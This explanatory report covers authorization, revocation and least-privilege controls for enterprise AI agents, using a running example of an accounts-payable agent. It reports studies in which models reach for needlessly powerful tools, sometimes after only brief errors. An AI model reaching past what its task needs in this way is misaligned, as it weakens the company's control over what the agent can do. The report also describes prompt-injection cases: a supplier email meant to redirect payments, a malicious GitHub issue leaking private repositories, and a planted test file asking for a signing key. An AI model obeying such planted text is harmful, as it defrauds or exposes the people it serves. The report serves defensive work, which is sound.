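# Continuous authorization and mid-session revocation for AI agents in enterprise systems

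## Agents, sessions and permissions

An AI agent is a language model with tools and credentials that chooses its own steps toward a goal. Companies give agents access to mail, finance systems, code and customer records, and the agents work for hours without a person approving each step. Continuous authorization means repeatedly deciding what an agent may do while it works, and enforcing each new decision. Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. Security teams have long applied both to employees and ordinary software. It is less clear how well existing security systems suit a program that chooses its own actions and keeps running after the person who started it has left for the day.

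Suppose a company pays its suppliers once a day. At 10:00 an accounts-payable agent starts work on behalf of a finance analyst. It reads supplier emails, matches the invoices in them to purchase orders, hands document checks to a sub-agent (a second agent that works on its instructions) and queues payments, which the company's payment system sends to the bank in a batch at 17:00. At 10:20 an email arrives that is intended to change a supplier's bank details. At 10:21 the security team withdraws the agent's access. The effect depends on which credentials the agent holds at that point and which systems still accept them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, describes a very similar agent and provides some realistic details.

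### One request, from sign-in to payment

Suppose that at 10:15 the agent asks the payment system to queue a payment of 4,200 euros to a supplier. The analyst signed in at 10:00 through the company's identity provider, a central service that holds the accounts of staff and software and confirms their identities to other systems. The provider checked the analyst's password and security key. This is authentication, which establishes who is asking. Authorization determines whether that party may do the particular thing it asks for. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a specific request.

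Under the OAuth standard, the analyst approves the agent's access at an authorization server instead of giving the agent a password. Outside programs once commonly received users' passwords, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. Programs gained far more access than they needed, and users could not cut off one program without cutting off all of them. The analyst's approval is a grant, a recorded decision that the agent may do certain things under stated conditions. Based on the grant, the server issues an access token, a digital credential that the agent presents with each request and that usually expires at a set time. The token also carries scopes, which are named permissions. The coalition's invoice agent has scopes such as `view:invoices` and `propose:payments`, for certain cost centres only.

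The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token. While the refresh token works, the agent can keep replacing access tokens that expire after ten minutes. The session (the period in which a system accepts the agent's actions based on one sign-in or grant) can therefore last all day.

Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define as tokens that anyone who has them can use without proving control of a cryptographic key. Stopping the agent's process at 10:21 therefore does not invalidate its token. A copy in a log file or held by a sub-agent works as well as the original.

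The agent reaches the payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server sits in front of the payment system and offers its functions to the agent as tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the rules, requires the agent's software to attach the access token to every web request and the server to check that the token was meant for it. If the token is invalid or expired, the server returns error code 401. If the token is valid but has too few scopes, the server should return a 403 with a list of the scopes the operation needs, and the agent's software can then ask the authorization server for more. It should request the old and new scopes together so that it keeps permissions it needs elsewhere. Authority therefore tends to accumulate over a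 session, which works against least privilege, the principle that a program holds only the permissions its present job needs.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and talks to it over standard input and output takes its credentials from the local environment instead. A company may therefore use MCP without anything checking a token.

A valid token with the right scope may not be enough to approve the 10:15 request. In many designs, a gateway intercepts the request first. The gateway is a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request based on a decision made by another component, the policy decision point. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the identity-standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends this split so that security staff can manage the rules centrally and developers don't have to. The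 coalition's sample rule for payments allows a call if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000 (the agent's 4,200 euros is within this limit), the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70.

A self-contained token holds information from when it was issued, whereas the decision point can look up the current supplier list and risk score. If someone changes their mind at 10:21, the decision point can therefore apply the change before any token expires, provided that the request passes through it. MCP's July 2026 release makes gateways somewhat easier to build. The tool's name is now in a header of the web request, where a gateway can read it without opening the body, according to the maintainers' post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That is enough to enforce a rule like "this agent may not queue payments".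 The amount and the supplier are still in the body, so the coalition's rule needs a gateway that reads the body too.

In the last leg, the MCP server calls the payment system. South notes that MCP had not standardised how the server authenticates there, so companies often improvise. If the server uses one credential for all its callers, the payment system's log identifies only the server, not the caller it is acting for. The payment system records the payment as queued at 10:15. The money leaves in a batch run at 17:00, which does not itself require the agent to present a token again.

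### Borrowed, own and delegated identity

The 10:15 request may reach the payment system under the identity of the analyst behind it, the agent, or both. This affects what an auditor can reconstruct afterwards and what an administrator can switch off.

The quickest arrangement is to let the agent work inside the analyst's own session. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this kind of access impersonation, meaning that the agent is indistinguishable from the analyst within the rights that a token covers. If new bank details are entered in the supplier file at 10:20, the log attributes the change to the analyst, whether the analyst or the agent made it. To stop the agent, the administrator has to end the analyst's access too, as with a shared password. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, adds that the agent inherits all the user's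 permissions, however narrow its task. That is true of a borrowed session but not of all impersonation, since Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation tokens with limited scope or a single use. Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing mostly act under the user's identity by default, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

The agent can instead have its own identity. OAuth supports this through the client-credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and gets a token that names no user. The log then identifies the agent, and an administrator can disable the agent while the analyst keeps working. But the log no longer identifies the analyst, and the payment system cannot determine from the token on whose authority the agent queued the payment.

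It also matters how many programs share the identity. Kalyanasundaram, who works for the identity vendor WSO2, objects that companies often give agents service accounts, which have no designated owner and no expiry. He cites an industry report of roughly 144 non-human identities for every human one. Vendors have a stake in figures like that, but his complaint about ownerless accounts holds without it. SPIFFE, a standard for software identity, is a better foundation because it provides for short-lived identities that rotate automatically. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the company Block uses SPIFFE in production with OAuth and related standards. The coalition recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, but it also lists a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one service-account identity. Under that pattern, an administrator could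 not use the identity to switch off the document-checking sub-agent alone.

Delegation keeps both names. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the analyst and a token that represents itself, and asks for a new one to use at the payment server. This is OAuth token exchange. In the new token the `sub` claim (a claim is a labelled statement inside a token) contains the analyst's identifier, and a further claim, `act`, short for actor, contains the agent's:

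- `sub`: the analyst
- `act.sub`: the accounts-payable agent, instance started at 10:00
- `scope`: `propose:payments`

Jones and colleagues point out that if the agent sends only the analyst's token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. If it also sends its own token, an auditor can see that this copy of the agent queued the payment on this analyst's authority, and an administrator can block the agent without blocking the analyst. A policy can also check both parties, as the coalition's payment rule does with its two role conditions, so the agent is allowed to do no more than the analyst could, and often much less.

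Delegation has weaknesses that matter at 10:21. The exchange happens once and does not tightly link the old tokens to the new one, so revoking the token the agent started from does not in itself invalidate the token it received. Whether the revocation carries over depends on the implementation. When the agent passes work to its sub-agent, nested `act` claims can record the chain, but a receiving system must base its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level claims, and may treat earlier actors only as information. Products may also differ in where they put the agent's name. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), observes that the standards provide the `act` claim but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

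An agent that starts on a timer at night has no user present to delegate rights to it. This is one reason Kalyanasundaram and the coalition both provide for an agent's own rights alongside delegated ones. The coalition's invoice agent presents its own credentials together with a token that identifies the user, as does the accounts-payable agent.

### What an administrator can switch off

With that arrangement, the security team can choose at 10:21 how much access to withdraw, from the analyst's whole account down to a single token. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that every system honours the withdrawal immediately.

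| What the team withdraws | What stops in the example | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's user account | The analyst cannot sign in, and the agent can no longer act on the analyst's authority. The agent keeps any rights of its own. | The analyst's mail and ledger access, and every other agent that works for the analyst |
| The agent's registration | No copy of the agent can authenticate anywhere in the company. | Invoice processing for all other analysts, until staff register the agent again |
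| The running instance | The copy that started at 10:00 loses access, whatever it is doing. A replacement copy could open the same 10:20 email. | Any other task which that copy had in hand |
| The session | All work that rests on the 10:00 sign-in stops. The agent's own rights survive, and a new sign-in can start the work again. | Other tasks that the analyst began under the same sign-in |
| The task grant | The agent can no longer process today's invoices or queue payments for them. It can still do unrelated work. | Today's unfinished invoices |
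| A single access token (here, for the payment server) | The agent can queue no more payments with that token. It still reads mail and matches invoices, and it can ask for a new token. | Almost nothing |

Withdrawing the single token is easy but may achieve little, because the agent can use its refresh token to get a new one within seconds. Withdrawing the task grant looks like the best response to the 10:20 email, since it stops the payments without affecting anything else. The company can do this only if it had already tied the agent's tokens to a particular task, rather than giving the agent one broad set of permissions at installation.

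MCP dropped its protocol-level sessions in July 2026. Each request now stands alone, so any copy of a server can answer it, and the security team has no connection to close at the protocol level. Ending a session therefore means that the authorization server stops renewing tokens and that each MCP server, or the gateway in front of it, refuses the tokens already in circulation.

South also distinguishes revocation, which invalidates an agent's active credentials, from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its access rights from every connected system. South argues that a compromised agent should be de-provisioned, because an identity whose tokens have been revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, which an attacker could use to get back in. De-provisioning would be a drastic response to a single suspicious email, since the company would lose its invoice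 processing over a message that the agent may have ignored. It makes more sense when there is evidence that someone has taken over the agent's identity.

None of these withdrawals by itself removes the 4,200 euro payment from the 17:00 batch. The agent was authorized to queue the payment when it did so, and someone has to deal with it in the payment system.

### How an agent's session differs

Most of these mechanisms were developed for two kinds of user, employees and fixed scripts. A script runs fast and unattended, but its steps are known in advance, so an administrator can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An employee chooses the steps, but works slowly and with colleagues nearby. The accounts-payable agent works as fast as a script and chooses its own steps as an employee does.

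South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction from a marketing analyst into hundreds of calls within seconds, pausing campaigns and moving funds. At close to that rate, an agent could work through a large part of a supplier file in the minute between 10:20 and 10:21. South prefers rules set beforehand to one-by-one approvals because a person asked to approve each call would soon be clicking "yes" without reading.

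An agent's latitude makes its permissions hard to define. Kalyanasundaram observes that the same agent identity may attempt very different actions from one run to the next, because its behaviour depends on the data it encounters. This also makes monitoring harder. If a script that has only ever read invoices edits a supplier record, something is plainly wrong, but an agent with the same history may make that edit because it found a legitimate correction in incoming mail.

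The agent differs most from a script in how it handles that mail. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. An ordinary script copies the text of the 10:20 email into a field, but a language model may act on instructions in that text. Attacks that exploit this are known as prompt injection. Employees fall for fraudulent invoices too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may well work on all of them. In May 2025, according to Kalyanasundaram, security researchers showed that a malicious entry in a public GitHub issue tracker could make an AI assistant connected through MCP leak data from its user's private repositories. A check made only at sign-in would not catch such an attack, because the agent and its token are both genuine.

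An employee's session ends when the employee logs off, but the agent's work can outlast both the sign-in and its first access token, and the payments it queues take effect later still. In South's example, an agent enrols a new employee over days or weeks, dealing with the IT, personnel and benefits systems in turn. Short-lived tokens tied to a user's session do not suit such a job, so the agent needs a lasting identity of its own, which is also more valuable to steal. OAuth's refresh tokens help with shorter gaps, though under MCP's rules client software should not count on receiving one.

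### Where the existing standards stop

South's paper for the OpenID Foundation is the fullest account of what current standards cover. It finds them adequate for agents that work within a single trust domain (one organisation whose identity provider authenticates everyone) while the user is present. In that setting, OAuth 2.1 secures the agent's access to tools, and single sign-on lets staff use their company accounts. SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, can manage agents much as it manages employees, although the extension for agents was still experimental in 2025.

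The paper finds gaps outside those conditions, including work that continues without the user and work that crosses from one organisation to another. When agents delegate to other agents, they lack a clear way to narrow permissions at each step, and South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved. No popular protocol exists for agents that serve several people at once. South imagines a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because its owner can, and no standard mechanism limits its answers to what everyone in the channel may see.

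Part of this has changed since October 2025. South described an IETF draft that lets a company's identity provider vouch for a user to an outside service, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has since adopted it as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to the MCP documentation, the security team now decides in one place which MCP servers employees' software may reach, instead of each employee authorizing each server. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the extension is now stable, and that users sign in once and then reach approved servers without further set-up. The security team at 10:21 therefore has one place to stop new tokens from being issued, but this does not deal with tokens that servers have already accepted.

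The accounts-payable agent starts the day in a situation that South considers well covered, with one company, one identity provider and an analyst present. It moves outside that situation as soon as it hands a document to its sub-agent, and again when the analyst signs off with payments still waiting for the 17:00 batch.

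## Limiting an agent to what its task needs

The less access the accounts-payable agent has at 10:20, the less harm the supplier email can do before the security team acts at 10:21. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle of least privilege to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Under this principle, the agent can read purchase orders because its job requires it, but it cannot edit every supplier record.

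Ordinary software often fails to meet this standard too. *OAuthHub* (2026), a study of apps that connect to Google accounts, gives the example of Slack's Google Drive add-on. The add-on requests permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although it only needs to create files and change who can open them.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

Unlike a script, an agent chooses its steps after it receives access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent may discover a resource or switch to a different tool only after it has seen intermediate results. For example, an agent processing invoices may not need the contract archive until an invoice cites a new unit price. The original grant must allow for such discoveries without permitting everything that might follow from them.

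Least privilege for the task also depends on the agent's plan, which it has yet to choose. The agent could check an invoice itself or send it to a hosted document service, but using the service would require permission to disclose the invoice to another company.

A task may not have a single minimum set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases where several sets are each just sufficient and none is narrower than the others. For example, an agent could confirm a delivery by reading either the warehouse's receipts or the purchasing team's mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, so someone at the company has to decide which exposure is more acceptable.

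### Five levels of restriction

A company can restrict the agent at five levels. The table gives an example permission at each level and something that permission would not stop.

| Level | Permission for the accounts-payable agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The agent's tool list covers mail, invoice matching and payments. It has no tool for editing supplier records. | The agent queues a payment that no invoice supports. |
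| Tool calls | The payment tool works only after the agent has matched an invoice to a purchase order. | The agent matches one invoice and then pays a different supplier. |
| Arguments | The supplier and amount must equal those on the matched invoice, and the bank account must come from the supplier file. | A forged invoice matches a real purchase order. |
| Data returned | A mail search returns only messages from the invoices mailbox. | One of those messages contains hostile instructions. |
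| Delegation | The sub-agent may read the one document it received and report whether it is valid. It cannot read mail or queue payments. | The sub-agent reports that a forged document is valid. |

A server may still accept calls to a tool that is hidden from the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools they expose to the agent, but by default do not authorize each call.

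Arguments matter most for an agent that handles money, because the legitimate action and the fraudulent one often use the same tool. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a task from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking work that includes planted instructions meant to redirect them. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the standing rent payment to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect another standing payment to an attacker. Both requests call the same update function, so a rule that checks only tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

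Rules that check each call separately can also miss the combined effect of several calls. The coalition's payment rule from the previous section limits each payment to 5,000, so it would allow forty payments of 4,900 to an approved supplier. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

### Deriving permissions from a task

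The simplest method is to write the rules by hand. Microsoft advises companies to build roles around small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", and to separate reading from writing. Staff can review the rules before the agent runs, and no language model has to interpret them. But the rules tend to loosen over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than intended. Roles that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together, for instance when one agent can read mail, files and a code repository. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore proposes combining a ceiling for each role with a classifier that identifies the current task and a list of forbidden combinations.

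Hand-written rules have a more basic problem when one agent does many jobs, because a policy that allows every job is too broad for any one of them. MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), instead selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. It uses the hierarchy of OAuth scopes, in which a broad scope implies narrower ones, and an optimisation program picks the sufficient set with the lowest weight. *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether this set is unique. If it isn't, the result depends on the weights someone assigned to the permissions.

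A system can also derive a policy from the words of the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which authorizes a particular task instead of a general kind of operation. Many people object that natural language is too ambiguous for this, and *Beyond OAuth* responds that escrow services and smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain) already authorize specific tasks. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because an escrow agreement spells out its terms, while a request to "process today's invoices" does not specify whether to include an invoice that arrived last night.

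The the choice of text used to set permissions also matters. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that a user's request and text extracted from a document deserve different levels of trust and should not have equal power to widen access. A system can enforce this by using trusted input to set the agent's maximum permissions before the agent reads anything else. The analyst's instruction at 10:00 could then justify queuing payments, but nothing in the 10:20 email could add permission to edit supplier records.

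Other systems, such as AgenTRIM (Betser et al., 2026), restrict the tools an agent can use at each step. The accounts-payable agent might have only mail and document tools while it reads invoices, and get the payment tool when it has a match. This reduces the opportunity for misuse, but the company still needs rules for the payment tool's arguments once the agent can use it.

### Progent and CapScope

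Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy's rules allow or forbid calls depending on their arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules, applying the prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule allows. The model can revise the policy as the agent gathers information. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, determines whether each revision would allow any call the current policy blocks. If it would, the revision requires approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

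On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark with planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer had relatively little to do after reviewing the initial policy.

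The remaining attacks on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's legitimate permissions, such as text that persuades an agent to favour one of several valid products. A forged invoice that matches a real purchase order would be similar. *AGENTCAP* (2026) reports a newer system that matches Progent's attack rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and completes more legitimate tasks.

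*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that gives each sub-agent its own permissions. Before anything reads the project's files, a language model uses only the developer's request and the file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The software sets these as a fixed limit on permissions, and each sub-agent then receives permission to use some of them.

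In their example, one sub-agent runs tests and another edits the source code. A planted test file prints an official-looking notice asking for a new signing key, which would let the attacker forge login tokens. The test runner reads the notice but has no permission to write files. A policy shared by the whole task would have to permit the edit, because the other sub-agent needs to change source files. The document-checking sub-agent is in the same position as the test runner, since it reads untrusted text and has no reason to queue payments.

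Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs of each:

- With no restrictions, the injected action took place in 47 runs.
- A fixed list of forbidden actions barely helped, with 46, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that the list did not mention.
- One policy per task, shared by all the sub-agents, reduced the number to 33.
- CapScope reduced it to 3.

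Agents using CapScope finished 68 repairs, as many as under the shared policy and only four fewer than the unrestricted agents. In two of the seven failures, the ceiling had left out a write permission that the repair needed. The other five came from poor hand-offs between sub-agents or from timeouts. But the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because the model often repeated requests that CapScope had refused. The experiment used one model and small tasks, so the ceiling may omit needed permissions more often on longer jobs.

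### When the agent chooses the stronger tool

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more power than its task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in 544 simulated scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, and the agent had five turns. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a scenario against the agent if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

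Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reached 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An accounts-payable agent might respond to a brief fault in the invoice system by using an administrator's database tool.

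General safety training did not reliably reduce the use of needlessly powerful tools. One method lowered a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at this habit worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%. These were simulations with interchangeable tools, and human reviewers had removed scenarios where it was unclear which tool was more powerful. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would face such a choice.

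### Elastic least privilege

An agent can hardly limit the privilege it uses without information about how much each action requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes telling the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, how much of a budget each permission would use. The agent has a small baseline of access that uses none of this budget. It can obtain more access within limits set by its owner, but each extra permission draws on the budget, which refills over time, and the extra access expires. A separate ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions regardless of the budget.

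The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the power of one extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each *h* starts at 1 and is higher if the agent has recently made many requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of that combination already present.

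The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. The value of *s* is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are, and the system refuses the third. In the proposal's example, a coding agent that has read public comments would use 1.5 units a minute to read a repository's code, and 12 to read and write it. An agent that diagnosed a fault first and requested write access only for the repair would use 93 units, compared with 240 if it requested both permissions for twenty minutes at the outset.

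The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long, even if the planner ignores the prices. It does not limit the harm done in that time, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. The ceiling would forbid the accounts-payable agent's normal work, which combines reading emails from outsiders, handling confidential supplier data and queuing payments. The company would have to approve payments as exceptions, or have a trusted process pass checked invoice data to a separate session that never reads the emails.

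The worked example is an illustrative simulation, so it cannot show whether real planners respond to prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of the idea on the same 544 scenarios with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" to each tool's description, without enforcing anything. The rate at which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels about response time had no such effect, so the model was reacting to the privilege labels' content and not just to extra text.

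Much of this improvement came from agents delaying their use of powerful tools, not avoiding it. On four of the models, most of the drop was offset by cases where the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool always worked the second time. The original measure misses these cases. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on that measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry. With both, the share of tasks Qwen3.5-397B completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. This is encouraging for such a simple change, but about half the tasks were still unfinished or finished with more privilege than necessary.

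### Do narrow permissions break useful work?

A company might doubt that limiting an agent's permissions is worthwhile, because narrow permissions leave the agent stuck or repeatedly asking for more, while permissions broad enough to avoid this may stop very little. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the approvals weren't necessarily mistaken, but the high rate suggests that a narrow grant can become a broad one if the user is asked to approve each action the system refuses.

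Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence on the trade-off. Using AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, they tested each defence on thousands of calls that the agent might make, including calls the task did not need. Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the defence would allow, weighted by potential harm. An irreversible payment to a third party counts 27 times as much as a harmless read. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the policy decisions.

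| Defence | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which judges each call from the user's request | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL, which tracks where data came from | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A, which writes one access policy per task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which judges each call without a task policy | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

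Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but the agent completes far more tasks under Progent. The amount of lost work therefore depends heavily on how well the policy fits the task, not only on how narrow the permissions are. When a smaller model wrote the policies, Progent reduced task completion by 5.2 percentage points and its leakage rose to 13.1%.

The other half of the objection is also too strong. A list of permitted tool names, with no limits on arguments, would have blocked 510 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. But the 99 it allowed include cases like the redirected standing payment, which are the kind a finance department worries about. A list of exact permitted arguments allowed only one attack, but the researchers wrote that list from the benchmark's answers, which a company does not have in advance. For payments, a company's purchase orders and supplier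 file are close to those answers, so argument rules look well worth the effort. They look less worthwhile for open-ended research, where nobody can list the right documents beforehand.

### What a fair evaluation would measure

Most tests report how many attacks succeeded and how many legitimate tasks the agent completed. Sharma and colleagues object that a defence can look safe only because the model ignored the planted text and never attempted the dangerous call. A later model might attempt it, or the same model might after reading a more persuasive email. Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend measuring the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as those that occur.

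Evaluations should count false denials separately. Sharma and colleagues distinguish refusals of calls that a task requires from refusals of calls that are legitimate but optional. With the larger model, Progent refused 23% of the optional calls and CaMeL refused 41%. Such refusals may not stop the task, but they slow it down and may prompt the agent to try something riskier. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a test design that includes a separate recovery step after each denial and uses permissions that researchers have reviewed for each task. This design makes it easier to tell whether a failure comes from enforcing the rules or from writing the wrong ones.

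A test also has to include the people who handle exceptions. For the accounts-payable agent, the company would want to know how many approval requests staff receive per hundred invoices, how long they take to answer, and how many fraudulent requests they approve. It would also want to know how many valid payments miss the 17:00 batch because a request was wrongly refused.

One run of such a test would not be enough, because the models that write policies can produce a different one each time. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs with identical input, which is more than the difference between the four tightest defences in the table.

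## Issuing access only when it is needed

A permission can be narrow and still be available all day. The accounts-payable agent spends only a few minutes a day queuing payments, but if its payment permission lasts from 10:00 to 17:00, an attacker who hijacks the agent through an email can use that permission at any time in between. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, describes a procurement agent with this problem. Its owner gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at installation. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

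Companies have long had the same problem with human administrators, and much of what they do about it also works for agents.

### Privileged access management

Privileged access management (PAM) is the practice of controlling accounts that can do unusual damage. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists accounts-payable specialists among the people who hold such accounts. NIST archived the draft without finishing it, but it remains a clear description of the practice.

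Some PAM systems let several people share one powerful account. In one of NIST's lab set-ups, a user signed in with a password and a one-time code. A launcher then took the shared account's password from a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, and opened the target application for the user. When the session closed, the system changed the shared account's password. Other PAM systems let each person use their own account and raise its rights on the target machine for a fixed time.

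| Practice | For a human administrator | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credential vault | An encrypted store holds the passwords of powerful accounts. | This carries over, but the vault should release secrets only to software whose memory the model cannot read. |
| Check-out and rotation | The administrator borrows a password, and the system changes it afterwards. | The agent should not borrow passwords, because it could repeat one in an email or a log. Other software should fetch a short-lived token instead. |
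| Just-in-time elevation | The account gains extra rights for a limited time. | This carries over, but the limit should be one action or a few, since an agent can do a lot in an hour. |
| Approval | A manager or colleague agrees to the request. | This works for rare, serious actions. An agent makes too many requests for a person to read them all. |
| Recorded session | A proxy (a server in the middle) relays the session and may record it. | The proxy should log each call with its arguments and the task behind it. |
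| Live termination | Someone closes the connection while the administrator is working. | The agent's software can simply reconnect, so the proxy must also refuse its later calls. |
| Emergency accounts | Staff use these when the normal access system fails. | Only people should have them. An agent with an emergency account could get round every other control. |

Waltermire and colleagues advise privileged users to work from a dedicated computer that they never use for email or web browsing. This PAM rule is particularly hard to apply to the accounts-payable agent, which reads outsiders' email and queues payments in the same session. A company can restore some of the separation by preventing the model that reads the email from accessing the payment credential.

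### Zero standing privilege

A standing privilege is a permission that stays in place whether or not any task is using it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) defines zero standing privilege as an arrangement in which an agent never possesses a credential or access right at rest. The company grants access for a specific task and revokes it automatically when the task is complete. For example, the accounts-payable agent should have a working permission to queue payments only when it has a payment to queue.

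Zero standing privilege limits how long a permission exists, whereas least privilege limits what it covers. Permission to read one supplier's invoices is narrow, but it is still a standing privilege if it never expires. Full control of the supplier file for one minute is not a standing privilege, but it gives far more access than an invoice check needs. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance does not separate the two, because it defines zero standing privilege as access that is both short-lived and limited to the task. Companies should want both, but they need to check each one separately. A minute of full control is fairly safe with a person who types slowly, but an agent could rewrite many supplier records in that time.

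An agent needs some form of access just to request more. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the credential that proves the program's identity from the authority to act, which the system issues only after evaluating the user, the policy and the proposed call. Some products already support such identity credentials. According to *AI Identity*, HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, so an agent no longer needs a separate stored password to log in. The identity credential may last all day if it only lets the agent make requests.

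### How a broker acts for the agent

A credential broker is a service that holds or obtains credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. With a broker in place, the 10:15 payment would go as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity to the broker and asks it to queue 4,200 euros for a named supplier against a named invoice.
2. The broker checks the request against policy, including the amount, the supplier and the analyst's role.
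3. If the policy allows the payment, the broker obtains a short-lived credential that covers this operation.
4. The broker calls the payment system itself, using the arguments it has just checked.
5. It records the call, removes any secrets from the response and tells the agent that the payment is in the queue.

The agent never sees the credential, so a hostile email cannot make the agent reveal it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) tested this with a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. The broker gives the agent a handle that works only in the current session and only for a certain kind of request. For a web request, the broker fixes the permitted address and the message structure, and rejects any login details the agent tries to add. In trials with prompts designed to extract a web API key, two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never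 did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

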